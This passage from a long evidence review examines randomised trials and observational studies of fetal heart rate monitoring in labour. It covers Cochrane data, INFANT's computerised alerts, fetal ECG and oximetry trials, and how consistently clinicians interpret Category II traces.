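The slight advantage for monitoring in Cochrane's pooled figures for deaths comes entirely from the Athens trial. Across all 11 trials that reported deaths, there were 50 deaths with monitoring and 57 with listening. Without Athens, there were 48 in each group, out of about 16,000 babies per group.

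There are reasons to doubt the Athens result. Researchers assigned women by tossing a coin, and Alfirevic and colleagues consider the uneven groups, 746 and 682, a sign that something went wrong. This is weak evidence, since a fair coin would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. A bigger problem is that the reviewers found no sign that anything stopped staff from seeing the result of the toss before they enrolled a woman. The babies' blood tests also fit poorly with the deaths. If monitoring had saved babies by catching oxygen shortage early, fewer monitored babies should have had acidaemia at birth, but 31 of 739 had a pH below 7.10, compared with 18 of 680 in the listening group. Both this difference and the difference in deaths, which rests on 11 babies, could be due to chance.

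The largest study gives little support to monitoring everyone. At Parkland Hospital in Dallas, Leveno and colleagues (1986) studied 34,995 pregnancies while the hospital alternated monthly between monitoring every woman whose baby staff considered viable and monitoring only those with high-risk pregnancies. Alfirevic and colleagues used the 14,618 low-risk women, whose monitoring depended on the policy. Four of their babies died and one had seizures in the months of universal monitoring, compared with five who died and three who had seizures in the other months.

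Alfirevic and colleagues rate this design as open to bias because everyone knew which policy was in force. Still, women cannot easily choose the month in which they go into labour, so the groups were probably similar. The study's main limitation is that high-risk babies were monitored in both sets of months, so it cannot show whether monitoring helps them.

Records from routine care look much more favourable to continuous monitoring. In the 1970s several hospitals reported that fewer babies died when staff used the monitor. Contemporary OB/GYN points out that these studies often compared monitored births with births from earlier years, and the care of sick newborns was improving over the same period. The most prominent modern study of such records, by Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2011), compared monitored and unmonitored births among 1,732,211 babies born alive in the United States in 2004.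 According to ACOG, it found that monitored babies had lower mortality in the first days of life, and therefore lower infant mortality.

A study that large can detect effects far too small for the trials to detect, but its size does not make the two groups comparable. The comparison depends on the unusual 11% of women who went without monitoring. Some of them presumably chose a birth with little intervention and had healthy babies. Others may have arrived too late for a monitor, or had babies so premature that staff did not expect them to survive. Parkland, for example, had a rule of monitoring only viable babies. Even a modest number of these very premature babies in the unmonitored group would make monitoring look protective. A study of live births also leaves out babies who die during labour, and those are the deaths monitoring should be best at preventing.

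The case for continuous monitoring is stronger when only the deaths it could plausibly prevent are counted. Many babies die of infections, malformations or extreme prematurity, which a heart monitor cannot prevent, and including those deaths can hide a real benefit. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the INFANT protocol, cites an earlier meta-analysis that looked only at deaths attributed to oxygen shortage in labour. Monitoring reduced the odds of such a death by 58%, but the confidence interval runs from 2% to 83%, so the data barely exclude no effect. Knowing how staff had monitored the labour could also have influenced how each death was classified. The result justifies keeping the question open but is too uncertain to show whether monitoring prevents these deaths.

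The trials were also too small to settle whether monitoring prevents deaths. Alfirevic and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 50,000 women to show that monitoring prevents one death per 1,000 births. Their interval for deaths runs from about 1.4 fewer to 0.8 more per 1,000, and a reduction of 1.4 per 1,000 would be a major benefit. The trials failed to show a reduction in deaths, but they do not establish the common claim that monitoring "does not reduce deaths".

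A difference would be even harder to detect in a new trial, because deaths have become so rare. In INFANT, where every woman had continuous monitoring, the death rate was only about 0.3 per 1,000. If listening at intervals doubled that rate, a trial would need more than 150,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A definitive answer is therefore unlikely, and hospitals will have to choose without one.

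### Cerebral palsy and seizures

Only two of the trials followed children long enough to diagnose cerebral palsy. The larger was in Dublin, where MacDonald and colleagues (1985) enrolled 12,964 women. Seizures fell from 27 in the listening group to 12 in the monitored group, a difference that accounted for more than half of the reduction in the whole Cochrane review. By the age of four, however, 12 children in the monitored group and 10 in the listening group had cerebral palsy. If monitoring had reduced seizures by preventing brain damage, cerebral palsy should have fallen too. The follow-up included all 30 children who had survived seizures, and the paediatrician who examined them did not know which kind of monitoring their mothers had had.

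The Seattle result, from labours at roughly 28 to 32 weeks, is more alarming at first sight. Shy and colleagues (1990) reported that 16 of 82 monitored children (19.5%) had cerebral palsy, compared with 7 of 91 (7.7%) in the listening group. This trial raises the pooled risk ratio to 1.75, from 1.20 for Dublin alone.

It is hard to see how monitoring could have caused the extra cases, since the two groups had the same number of caesareans (19 each) and of babies with seizures (7 each), and almost the same number of deaths (17 and 18). The researchers also excluded about a third of the babies after assignment because they weighed more than 1,750 grams at birth. Alfirevic and colleagues think the difference may be due to chance, which seems the most reasonable explanation. The trial is still a reason not to assume that closer monitoring must help the most fragile babies.

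Defenders of the monitor usually argue that most cerebral palsy begins before labour. Alfirevic and colleagues accept this, and the obstetrician Ingemar Ingemarsson, in a comment published with their review, puts the share at 80% to 85%. If that is correct, even perfect monitoring and treatment could have prevented only about two of the ten cases in Dublin's listening group, a difference too small for a trial of that size to detect. This could explain why the trials found no effect on cerebral palsy, but it also means that the people who introduced monitoring to prevent the condition expected far more than it could deliver.

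A worrying trace is also a very poor predictor of cerebral palsy. Nelson and colleagues (1996), as Alfirevic and colleagues report, put the false-positive rate at 99.8%, even for traces with repeated late dips or reduced variability. About 499 of every 500 babies with such a trace did not develop cerebral palsy. As with the 99% figure from Arnold and Gawrys, this is mostly because the condition is rare. In Dublin about 1 child in 600 had cerebral palsy, so a sign that doubled the risk there would still be wrong 99.7% of the time. Nelson's figure means that a doctor who operates in response to every such trace to prevent cerebral palsy will almost always be operating when the baby was never going to have it.

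That leaves fewer seizures as the only clear benefit, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Ingemarsson points to a Swedish study of 43 teenagers who had suffered moderate brain injury from oxygen shortage at birth, most of them with seizures. Fifteen had cerebral palsy, 20 others had cognitive problems, and 8 had no difficulties. On that evidence, halving seizures would be a considerable achievement. But these teenagers all had a diagnosed brain injury, whereas newborns can have seizures for many reasons, including infections and strokes. Cerebral palsy is also a crude measure, and the Dublin children could have differed in subtler ways that nobody tested. Alfirevic and colleagues suggest tracing the people born in these trials, who are now adults, to find out.

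### How well the old trials describe hospitals today

The trials are old enough that their results may not hold today, but the difference could go either way. Staff now have better equipment and more training in reading traces, which might reduce needless operations. Yet Alfirevic and colleagues note that most of the technical additions since then, including computerised analysis, have shown no substantial clinical benefit. Caesareans have also become far more common. The US rate had reached 32.3% by 2008, compared with 3.6% in the trials' listening groups, so the same relative increase would now mean many more operations. However, hospitals that already operate so readily might react less to a monitor.

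Listening has also changed. Most of the trials had strict rules for how often staff listened, usually every 15 minutes and more often towards the end of labour. Staff could switch to continuous monitoring if they heard something wrong. In the Dublin trial, each woman had her own midwife. Staff broke the waters within an hour of admission and enrolled only women whose fluid was clear, which excluded some of the babies most likely to be in trouble. A busy ward that replaced its monitors with occasional, hurried listening could not count on the same results.

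## Trials that hid or revealed the extra warning

Replacing a monitor with a listening nurse changes several things at once, including how much time someone spends at the bedside. A later group of trials comes closer to isolating the effect of the warning. Every woman in these trials has continuous monitoring, and randomization determines whether staff also see an additional signal. In the strictest design, all the women wear the same type of sensor, but staff see its readings only in the open arm, not in the masked arm. The sensor is then equally likely to cause discomfort or infection in both arms, so any difference between them must come from chance or from what people did because they could see the signal.

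Such a trial does not measure a signal's accuracy, because even an excellent warning makes no difference if staff ignore it, have already noticed the problem or respond badly. Staff also know which arm a woman is in, because they can see whether the extra display is on. Researchers can later use the hidden readings from the masked arm to work out when staff would have received a warning.

### INFANT's colour-coded alerts

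INFANT is the largest of these trials. Its alerts needed no extra sensor, because the software analysed the trace staff were already recording. The protocol, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, explains why the planners expected the alerts to help. In an earlier study of 38 babies who were severely short of oxygen at birth, 87% had an abnormal trace, and staff took an average of 128 minutes to recognise the severe abnormalities. When the software's developers ran it on recordings of past labours, it did about as well as expert obstetricians. In labours that ended in stillbirth, it indicated a need to intervene more than six hours before staff did.

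Between 2010 and 2013, Brocklehurst and colleagues enrolled 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland and analysed the results for 46,042. For half of them, the software showed a blue alert for a mild abnormality, yellow for a moderate one and red for a severe one. It did not recommend any action, and staff received no additional training in responding to abnormal traces.

| | Alerts shown | Alerts not shown |
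|---|---|---|
| Poor outcome for the baby | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Caesarean | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Forceps or suction birth | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Scalp blood test | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Moderate alerts per hour, in women who had any | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Median time from last severe alert to birth | 58 minutes | 58 minutes |

A poor outcome meant death, a brain disturbance that required cooling, or at least 48 hours in the neonatal unit with signs of trouble at birth. There were 172 such babies with alerts and 171 without, most of them in the last and mildest group. Deaths and coolings together numbered 25 with alerts and 27 without. The confidence interval for the risk ratio was 0.82 to 1.25, which rules out the halving that the planners had hoped for but not an 18% reduction. Parents' reports on nearly 7,000 of the children at age two showed no difference in development.

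The difference in caesareans could easily be due to chance, since the counts are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. Brocklehurst and colleagues had hoped that software able to recognise a normal trace would prevent needless operations, but it did not. It also didn't produce the surge in operations that a simple theory of over-intervention would predict.

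Staff did act differently when the response was minor. They took fetal scalp blood samples for about one extra woman in every 124. Moderate alerts were 13% less frequent when staff could see them. The same share of women had at least one in both groups, so the difference was in repeat alerts. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have prevented repeats by reducing oxytocin after a first alert, but they have no direct evidence. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the action threshold for responses much less burdensome than surgery.

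The alerts were also very common. About 97% of women had at least one mild alert, 74% a moderate one and 11% a severe one, and a woman with any mild alerts typically had seven. A warning that goes off in nearly every labour gives staff almost no information about which baby is in trouble. Even the severe alerts were weak evidence of harm. Across both groups, 4,748 women had a severe alert, but only 343 babies had a poor outcome. Even if all of those babies had set off a severe alert, only about 7% of the women with one would have had a baby with a poor outcome.

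Many severe alerts came from errors in reading the baby's heart rate. Philip Steer, one of the investigators, examined 473 readable traces and judged the last severe alert to be a valid concern in 58% of them. In 27%, the software had been tracking the mother's heart rate, and in 8% it had misread rises in the baby's. Staff therefore had good reason to check before acting, and 58 minutes from alert to birth is not necessarily slow. But the time was the same whether or not staff could see the alert, so seeing it does not seem to have led them to deliver the baby sooner.

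The trial also offers a rare check on the worry that staff would rely on the software and leave women alone more often. Staff signed entries on the bedside computer with a thumbprint, so the researchers counted thumbprints per hour up to the first moderate alert or until the cervix was fully open, whichever applied. The rates were 4.22 with the software and 4.21 without it. This is a crude measure of attention, because a midwife can touch a screen and leave, but it gives no sign that staff became less attentive when there were no alerts.

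### Noticing a problem and responding to it

INFANT was based on the idea that babies come to harm because staff fail to notice abnormal traces. To test this, a panel reviewed the care of 71 babies who had both a bad outcome and metabolic acidosis, a severe form of acidaemia. The panel judged that suboptimal care had probably affected the outcome for 14 of the 35 babies whose mothers' alerts were displayed and 13 of the 36 others. In most of the preventable cases, staff had recognised the abnormal trace but then managed the labour badly, which an alert can do little to prevent.

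The software also often missed signs of trouble. In *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018) reviewed 71 cases with bad outcomes, the same number as the panel, and rated how well the software had read each trace. They judged its reading completely valid in only 24 cases. In 28 cases it scored 6 or less out of 10, mainly because it had missed dips in the heart rate (15 cases), low variability (seven) or contractions that were coming too often (five). They also found substandard care in 45 cases, more than the panel's 27, perhaps because their count includes lapses that did not affect the outcome.

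INFANT therefore does not clearly show what an accurate alarm would achieve, because its failure could have come from missed abnormalities, poor responses or both. The finding about poor responses also has a weakness, because the reviewers looked only at labours that had gone wrong. Decisions tend to look worse when people know they ended badly, and Brocklehurst and colleagues could not check how often staff had responded the same way and the baby had been fine.

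### Alerts with suggested responses

If the difficulty lies in the response, one remedy is to attach advice to the alert. *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis* (Ayres-de-Campos, Ugwumadu and colleagues, 2010) describes the plan for a second British trial, which did this with a Portuguese program called Omniview-SisPorto. Yellow alerts came with advice to monitor closely, orange alerts with advice to treat the cause of any oxygen shortage or take a scalp blood sample, and red alerts with advice to reverse the cause at once or deliver the baby. The advice was not binding. The program also warned staff when it had lost the signal or was picking up the mother's heartbeat, and suggested moving the sensor. These warnings were a kind of uncertainty flag, aimed at the error behind a quarter of INFANT's sampled severe alerts.

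In *Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis*, Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues report results for 7,730 women at five hospitals. Metabolic acidosis occurred in 16 babies with the alerts (0.40%) and 22 without them (0.58%), a risk ratio of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.36 to 1.31). Operations, scalp blood tests and the babies' other outcomes did not differ significantly.

This result is much weaker evidence against alerts than it looks, because the trial was far too small. The planners had expected acidosis to fall from 2.8% to 1.8%, a risk ratio of 0.64, which is close to the estimate of 0.69. But acidosis was only about a fifth as common as they had assumed. Detecting a fall from 0.58% to 0.40% with 80% power would take about 47,000 women, roughly the size of INFANT. In INFANT, there were more cases of metabolic acidosis with alerts (148) than without (131). INFANT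 tested a different program, so it does not settle whether the Portuguese one works, but it makes a large benefit from alerts of this kind less likely. The University of Porto, which sponsored the Portuguese trial and employed three of the people who planned it, receives royalties from the program.

### Adding the baby's ECG

Unlike software, which can only reinterpret the heart rate, some devices add new information. The most promising of these was the fetal electrocardiogram (ECG). It uses the scalp electrode to track the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical signal that can change shape when the baby is running short of oxygen. ACOG describes two encouraging European trials. In an English trial of 2,434 women in 1993, the added ECG analysis came with 46% fewer operative deliveries. A Swedish trial of 4,966 women in 2001 found less acidaemia and fewer operations for fetal reasons.

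In the US trial, *A randomized trial of intrapartum fetal ECG ST-segment analysis* (2015), Belfort, Saade and colleagues assigned 11,108 women to open or masked monitors that looked alike. The masked version worked as an ordinary heart rate monitor. The open version displayed the ECG analysis for staff to use when the trace was uncertain, and it came with a protocol for what to do. Poor outcomes occurred in 52 babies in the open group (0.9%) and 40 in the masked group (0.7%), a risk ratio of 1.31 with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.98. Caesarean rates were 16.9% in the open group and 16.2% in the masked group. The share of caesareans done for fetal reasons was also similar, at 30.7% and 33.1%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Intrapartum Fetal ECG ST-Segment Analysis* (2015).

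One component of the poor outcomes differed significantly. Five minutes after birth, 0.3% of babies in the open group had a very low score on the Apgar scale, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, against 0.1% in the other group. This does not show that the extra signal hurt babies, because trials that compare dozens of outcomes will produce a few such differences by chance. INFANT, which used the same cut-off, found fewer very low scores among babies whose mothers had alerts (43) than among the others (65).

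The contrast with Europe is harder to explain. Staff there may have used the device more skilfully, or the early trials may have overestimated its effect. A recent Australian trial supports the US result on surgery. *Comparison of effect of CTG + STan with CTG alone* (Kuah, Simpson and colleagues, 2023) found emergency caesarean rates of 22.2% with the ECG analysis and 22.1% without it.

### Measuring the baby's oxygen

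A fetal pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in the baby's blood through a sensor against its skin. It was supposed to reassure staff as well as warn them, so that they could hold off on surgery when the heart trace looked worrying but the oxygen level was normal.

The first large trial enrolled 1,010 women whose traces had already become abnormal. Staff saw the oxygen reading for about half of them.

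| Reason for caesarean | Trace and oxygen reading | Trace alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying trace | 4.5% | 10.2% |
| All other reasons | 24.4% | 15.7% |
| Total | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In the oximetry group, caesareans for worrying traces fell by more than half, but staff did more caesareans for dystocia, meaning labour that has stopped progressing, so the total did not fall. Both the investigators and MDedge's *Fetal pulse oximetry* report the rise in dystocia caesareans in this group. ACOG's guideline attributes the higher dystocia rate to the control group, which cannot be right. If the control group had had more caesareans for both reasons, its total would have been clearly higher than the oximetry group's, but it was slightly lower.

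Simple relabelling, in which staff operated on the same women but recorded a different reason, is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference. Reviewers assessed the labour charts without knowing which group each woman was in. They found that 89% of the caesareans for dystocia in the oximetry group and 91% in the control group met the definition of dystocia.

A second possibility is that worrying traces and slow labours go together. Porreco, Boehm and colleagues (2004), in *Dystocia in nulliparous patients monitored with fetal pulse oximetry*, found that a clearly worrying trace predicted a caesarean for dystocia even when the baby had enough oxygen. In the control group, some of these women would have had surgery for the trace before anyone could tell that labour had stalled. In the oximetry group, staff let labour continue after a good oxygen reading, then operated when it stalled anyway.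 On this account, the reading worked as intended but changed the reason for many operations without preventing them. This would explain a shift of about six percentage points, and the remaining three in the table could be chance.

The US Food and Drug Administration gave the device conditional approval in 2000 based on this trial. A much larger trial then enrolled 5,341 first-time mothers in early labour, all with the sensor in place. Caesarean rates were 26.3% when staff could see the reading and 27.5% when they could not. According to an expert comment quoted by Patient Care Online, the larger trial did not reproduce the earlier fall in caesareans for worrying traces or the rise in caesareans for dystocia. US hospitals stopped using the device.

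The smaller trial enrolled only women for whom a second test might change a decision, whereas the larger one included many whose traces never caused concern. The larger trial also had no protocol for when to deliver a baby with low oxygen. ACOG mentions a pooled analysis that leaves out this trial and one other and finds lower odds of a caesarean with the oximeter (odds ratio 0.61, confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96). Excluding the largest trial can easily change the result, so this finding is a reason to run another trial, not to use the device.

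*Association between intrapartum fetal pulse oximetry and adverse perinatal and long‐term outcomes* pools eight trials and also finds fewer caesareans for worrying traces (odds ratio 0.59), but no clear change in caesareans for dystocia. Results differed widely between trials. The total number of caesareans is a more reliable measure because it does not depend on which reason staff record. In the most recent Cochrane review of the oximeter, the risk ratio for all caesareans was 0.99.

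US regulators had approved both the oximeter and the ECG analysis on the basis of smaller trials before the large trials failed to show a benefit, according to *What we have learned about intrapartum fetal monitoring trials*, a review of the research network that ran both large trials. None of the four trials with a reported caesarean rate showed an increase close to the 63% that came with the original monitor in the Cochrane review. Staff in these later trials already had a continuous trace in both arms and were already operating on 16% to 28% of women. Adding a second warning signal may change practice far less than introducing the first.

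### Objections to INFANT and the case for newer indices

Devoe calls INFANT's results "questionable" because the same staff looked after women in both groups. The staff may have become better at reading traces without alerts after seeing the software's alerts on others, which would hide a real benefit. They may also have taken more care because they were in a study.

Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen that staff might learn from the alerts. They argue that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns however much they practise, so the software should still have helped them. They also note that scalp blood tests and repeated alerts differed between the groups, so staff were not treating everyone alike. The second argument is stronger because it rests on data, though some learning could still have happened. The panel judged that better care might have changed the outcome in 38% of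 cases, similar to earlier reports. This is evidence against a large learning effect, because staff who had learned a lot from the alerts should have done better. A trial that assigned whole hospitals to have the software or not would avoid most of this problem.

Another objection is that the alerts took no account of how long labour had lasted, how fast it was progressing or whether the baby had passed stool into the waters, all of which affect how a clinician reads a trace. Brocklehurst and colleagues accept this and recommend further development. But their protocol had described software that used the woman's clinical history and advised on managing the labour. If the developers' impressive early tests used that fuller version, those tests were a poor guide to what the trial's simpler alerts could do.

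Devoe proposes using the Fetal Reserve Index, a score that combines the trace with the frequency of contractions and risk factors in the mother, the baby and the labour. Staff update it every 20 minutes, and it places the baby in a green, yellow or red zone. In a study of past records, the index identified all 50 children who developed cerebral palsy, while a Category III trace identified 44% of them. In another study, 17.3% of 400 women with ordinary care had emergency operative deliveries, compared with 4.0% of 400 women whose staff used the index and more often tried simple measures first.

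The study did not assign the 800 women at random and included only births with normal outcomes, so it cannot show that holding back from surgery was safe. About a quarter of those normal labours also reached the red zone. If 1 child in 600 has cerebral palsy, as in the Dublin trial, even an index that caught every case would put about 150 unaffected babies in the red zone for each affected one. A rule that counted only long periods in the red zone might do better, since the affected babies stayed there for at least two hours.

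Devoe helped to develop the index and is now working on an AI version of it. One critic has called the index "junk science". Devoe rejects that description but agrees that it would take a sufficiently large randomised trial to convince clinicians. Devoe also writes that INFANT is the only large randomised trial to have tested the existing alert programs, which Devoe lists as including Omniview-SisPorto. But Nunes and colleagues had tested Omniview-SisPorto in 7,730 women years earlier.

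Frasch, Evans and Steer (2026) make the argument more combatively in *Artificial intelligence and the future of fetal heart rate monitoring*, an opinion piece for a physicians' website. They say that INFANT tested a way of reading traces that has barely changed since the 1970s. They want AI to analyse tiny beat-to-beat changes that people cannot see, alongside the Fetal Reserve Index, so that staff can act early with a change of position or medication. Steer helped to run INFANT, which gives Steer's criticism some weight. But Evans helped develop the index, and Frasch declared patent interests in fetal monitoring methods in an earlier commentary on INFANT (Frasch, Boylan and colleagues, 2017).

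A better detector may be possible. But even one that gives earlier warnings would depend on staff responding well, and the INFANT panel found that this was where care most often failed. Neither the index nor the heart rate analysis has been tested in a randomised trial that could show whether staff make better decisions with it.

In its 2025 guideline, ACOG recommends against "primary reliance" on computerised reading of the fetal heart rate and against routine use of ECG analysis and oximetry. All three recommendations are strong, based on moderate-quality evidence for computerised reading and oximetry and high-quality evidence for ECG analysis. Besides INFANT, ACOG cites a pooled analysis of more than 55,000 patients in which AI interpretation did not change how often babies had acidosis. The phrase "primary reliance" leaves room for software as an aid, which is odd given the evidence,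 because INFANT tested software as an aid, with staff making every decision. None of these trials addressed how labours would go if staff had to follow the software.

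## What clinicians do with an indeterminate reading

Some of the extra signals in these trials were meant to help staff with indeterminate traces, which US hospitals call Category II. An indeterminate reading works much like an uncertainty flag that comes on in most labours. Researchers can't randomly assign women to have indeterminate traces, so the evidence on how staff respond comes mainly from hospital records and from exercises in which clinicians read stored traces. Disagreement is easy to measure in the exercises because clinicians can all read the same traces, but no mother is waiting for a decision and a wrong answer has no consequences for the reader.

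### How often staff see a Category II trace

*The Cumulative Impact of Category II Tracings Throughout Labor on Neonatal Lactate* (Raghuraman, Frolova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,191 labours at one maternity unit, where nurses recorded the fetal heart tracing's category every half hour. Women spent an average of 42% of labour in Category II. The standard deviation was 33 percentage points, so the share ranged from almost none of labour to nearly all of it.

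According to ACOG, a Category II trace does not predict acidaemia. A long time in the category is slightly more informative. In the same 4,191 labours, 14.3% of babies had high lactate in their cord blood, a sign of oxygen shortage. Each additional percentage point of labour spent in Category II was associated with about 0.9% higher odds of this result. If a woman with a Category II trace for 20% of labour had a 14% risk, a woman with one for 60% would have about 43% higher odds, or a risk of about 19%. An increase of that size is a reason to watch her more closely, but it only weakly supports operating.

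Category II predicts so little partly because it covers such different traces, from a fast heart rate with nothing else wrong to repeated late dips with very little variability. ACOG lists features that should worry staff more, including absent variability, repeated late or abrupt dips, and an unexplained change from a normal to a fast rate. It also says the data are not good enough for staff to rely only on reassuring features such as moderate variability.

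Category II traces probably account for most of the 27.3% of first US caesareans that staff attribute to a worrying trace. In the US trial of fetal ECG analysis, about 5% of all women had a caesarean for fetal reasons, but under 1% of traces are Category III. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts women and the second counts traces. Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner also give Category II as a possible reason so many babies in their study had normal cord blood after a caesarean for a worrying trace.

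### How far readers agree

How often a trace counts as indeterminate depends heavily on the guidelines used. In *Agreement and accuracy using the FIGO, ACOG and NICE cardiotocography interpretation guidelines*, Santo, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues gave the last hour of 151 traces to 27 clinicians, nine in each of three cities. The clinicians used their usual guidelines: ACOG (US) in Boston, FIGO (international) in Lisbon and NICE (British) in London.

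| | Boston (US scheme) | Lisbon (FIGO) | London (NICE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13% | 9% | 30% |
| Indeterminate or suspicious | 81% | 52% | 33% |
| Abnormal | 6% | 39% | 37% |
| Agreement between readers | 73% | 64% | 55% |
| Kappa | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Acidaemia cases marked abnormal | 32% | 89% | 97% |

The Boston readers agreed most often, but only because they put nearly every trace in the same category. Two people who assigned categories at random in Boston's proportions would agree on about 68% of traces. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Boston had the lowest kappa.

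Under the US rules, most of the babies with acidaemia fell in the indeterminate category. The other two schemes caught more of them by classing more than a third of all traces as abnormal, which also produced more false warnings. Only seven babies had acidaemia, so the percentages in the last row are very uncertain. The groups also differed in training and in the paper speed of their traces, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Still, a trace that counts as a clear warning in one hospital can easily count as indeterminate in another.

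Even with the same rules, the number of traces placed in Category III, the rarest category, depends on who reads them. In *Comparison of a Novel Computerized Analysis Program and Visual Interpretation of Cardiotocography*, eight obstetricians each read 62 traces. Two of them found two Category III traces, and one found six.

The same reader may also classify the same trace differently on a second reading. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* (Lukhele, Mulaudzi and Gundo, 2025) describes an Irish study in which 28 midwives read three traces twice, two hours apart. Eight midwives (29%) changed their classification of the suspicious trace, five (18%) of the normal trace and three (11%) of the abnormal trace. With such small numbers, the differences between traces could be due to chance, but it is striking that any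 midwives changed their classification after only two hours.

A 2023 systematic review of 49 articles found the same general pattern on a larger scale. As Lukhele and colleagues summarise it, clinicians agree with their own earlier readings more than with other people's, and they agree more about basic features, such as the baseline, than about the overall category. *Interobserver agreement* (Rovas, Minkauskiene and colleagues, 2025) reports the second result again for six clinicians who read 84 traces. Clinicians seem to have less difficulty seeing the lines than combining several mildly worrying features into one judgement.

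Clinicians also disagree about treatment. In a Finnish study from the same review by Lukhele and colleagues, 31 obstetricians read 22 traces with notes about the mother. Agreement was 63% on decisions not to intervene and 55% on decisions to intervene. A woman's chance of an operation may therefore depend partly on who is on duty.

Better agreement would not necessarily make the readings more accurate. *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor* (Ben M'Barek and colleagues, 2024) asked 120 clinicians, mostly in France, to predict from the last 45 minutes of a trace whether the baby's cord blood pH would be below 7.15. Half of the 100 cases were below that level, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The clinicians were right 58% of the time, and those with more than eight years' experience did no better than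 beginners.

The clinicians did well on the worst cases, getting 80% right when the pH was below 6.98. Between 7.05 and 7.13 they got only 44% right, slightly worse than guessing. Yet the majority opinions of residents, midwives and obstetricians matched in 82% of cases. The three professions had apparently learned to read traces in the same way and to make the same mistakes. The test was harsh in that a baby with a pH of 7.13 hardly differs from one at 7.17, and the clinicians had very little information about the mother. But they were volunteers interested in the subject, and the website told them after each case whether they had been right.

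### Reading a trace when the outcome is known

Hospitals usually examine a trace most carefully after something has gone wrong, when everyone knows how the baby fared. *Does knowledge of fetal outcome influence the interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography* (Reif and Schott, 2016) reports an online study of what difference this knowledge makes, run at seven European university hospitals. In the study, 123 professionals read 42 traces without knowing the outcome. Two months later, 93 of them read the same traces in a different order, this time with the pH of each baby's cord blood.

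*Does knowledge of fetal outcome influence the interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography* found large changes in both directions:

| | Outcome unknown | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|
| pH 7.05 or lower: trace called abnormal | 44.7% | 67.5% |
| pH 7.05 or lower: urgent action recommended | 42.1% | 71.7% |
| pH 7.20 or higher: trace called abnormal | 23.4% | 14.1% |

There was no control group that reread the traces without being told the pH. But if readers had become stricter or more relaxed over the two months, their readings of both kinds of trace should have shifted the same way, not in opposite directions. Fewer readers took part in the second round, but that is also unlikely to have caused opposite shifts. Knowing the outcome seems to have changed even what readers saw, since they revised their assessment of every basic feature of the trace for the babies with the lowest pH.

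Hindsight therefore makes an indeterminate trace look like a clear warning that somebody missed. Reviews of bad outcomes, including the INFANT panel's, are open to this bias. If a department discusses only the labours that ended badly, its staff will also come to remember Category II traces as more dangerous than they are and act on weaker evidence next time. The study concludes that expert witnesses in court should read traces without knowing the outcome.

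### Showing every trace to more staff

Screens at a central desk might prevent missed warnings, but they also show ambiguous traces to more people, any of whom could raise a concern.

Hospital comparisons of central fetal monitoring have had inconsistent results. A three-year study by Withiam-Leitch and colleagues (2006), cited in Scerbo and Abuhamad's *Monitoring Fetal Health* (2015), found no difference in caesareans, intensive care admissions or low Apgar scores between periods with and without a central screen. At another hospital, 23.6% of 805 women on central monitoring had caesareans, compared with 18.1% of 817 women without it, but the babies' outcomes did not differ.

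In a later study, researchers compared the six months before and after a maternity unit unexpectedly lost its central system. The caesarean rate was 25.1% with the screens and 22.0% without them, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the use of a drug that prepares the cervix for labour. More than half of the midwives and obstetricians said they spent more time with the mother once the screens were gone. The unit had enough staff for one-to-one care, so the result may not apply to a ward where one nurse looks after several women.

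These studies do not show that central screens reliably increase surgery, and they give no sign of a benefit for babies. Staff can also miss an abnormal trace on a central screen, as happened in a labour that Scerbo and Abuhamad discuss. Two nurses were watching 16 traces on a 40-inch screen. One trace was in Categories II and III for at least 90 minutes before the birth, but no one recognised the problem, and the baby was born with a pH of 6.70 and serious brain injury. Each window showed only about ten minutes of the trace, whereas a paper strip lets staff look back over half an hour or more.

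Scerbo and Abuhamad also tested the problem in a laboratory, where people watched simulated traces in one, two or four windows. The participants detected fewer of the important changes as the number of windows rose and as time went on. They had no other tasks and no noise to distract them, so detection is probably worse at a real desk with 16 traces.

### Racial differences in caesareans for worrying traces

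Asian, Hispanic and Black women in the United States are more likely than white women to have a caesarean, according to ACOG. When a caesarean is unplanned, staff more often give a worrying trace as the reason if the woman is Black or Hispanic. Because of these differences, ACOG says hospitals urgently need to read and manage traces by the same standards for everyone.

An ambiguous signal leaves room for bias, because two clinicians can respond differently to the same Category II trace and both stay within the rules. But the pattern alone does not show that staff have a lower threshold for operating on Black and Hispanic women. These women may more often have conditions such as high blood pressure that put the baby at risk, or give birth in hospitals that operate more readily on everyone. The figures on reasons for caesareans cover only women who had one. If fewer Black women had caesareans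 for slow labour, the share of their caesareans done for worrying traces would rise even if staff responded to traces the same way for all women.

Researchers could test for bias more directly by showing clinicians identical traces with different details about the mother. They could also check whether the gap is larger for Category II traces, where staff have the most discretion, than for Category III. A third test could use cord blood results from babies delivered by these operations. If staff operate on weaker evidence when the mother is Black, a smaller share of those babies should have acidaemia, provided the underlying risks are similar.

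### Splitting the category into colours

One proposed remedy is to divide the indeterminate traces into smaller groups. A five-colour system grades traces from green to red by the risk of acidaemia, and Arnold and Gawrys explain that three of its levels fall within Category II. If the risk is above the threshold for acting at some of those levels and below it at others, separating them should improve decisions.

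The evidence ACOG cites comes from a case-control study at one hospital, which included only 24 babies with acidaemia. Of these, 19 (79%) had an orange or red trace, while 3 (12%) had a Category III trace. The 95% confidence interval around the 79% is roughly 60% to 91%.

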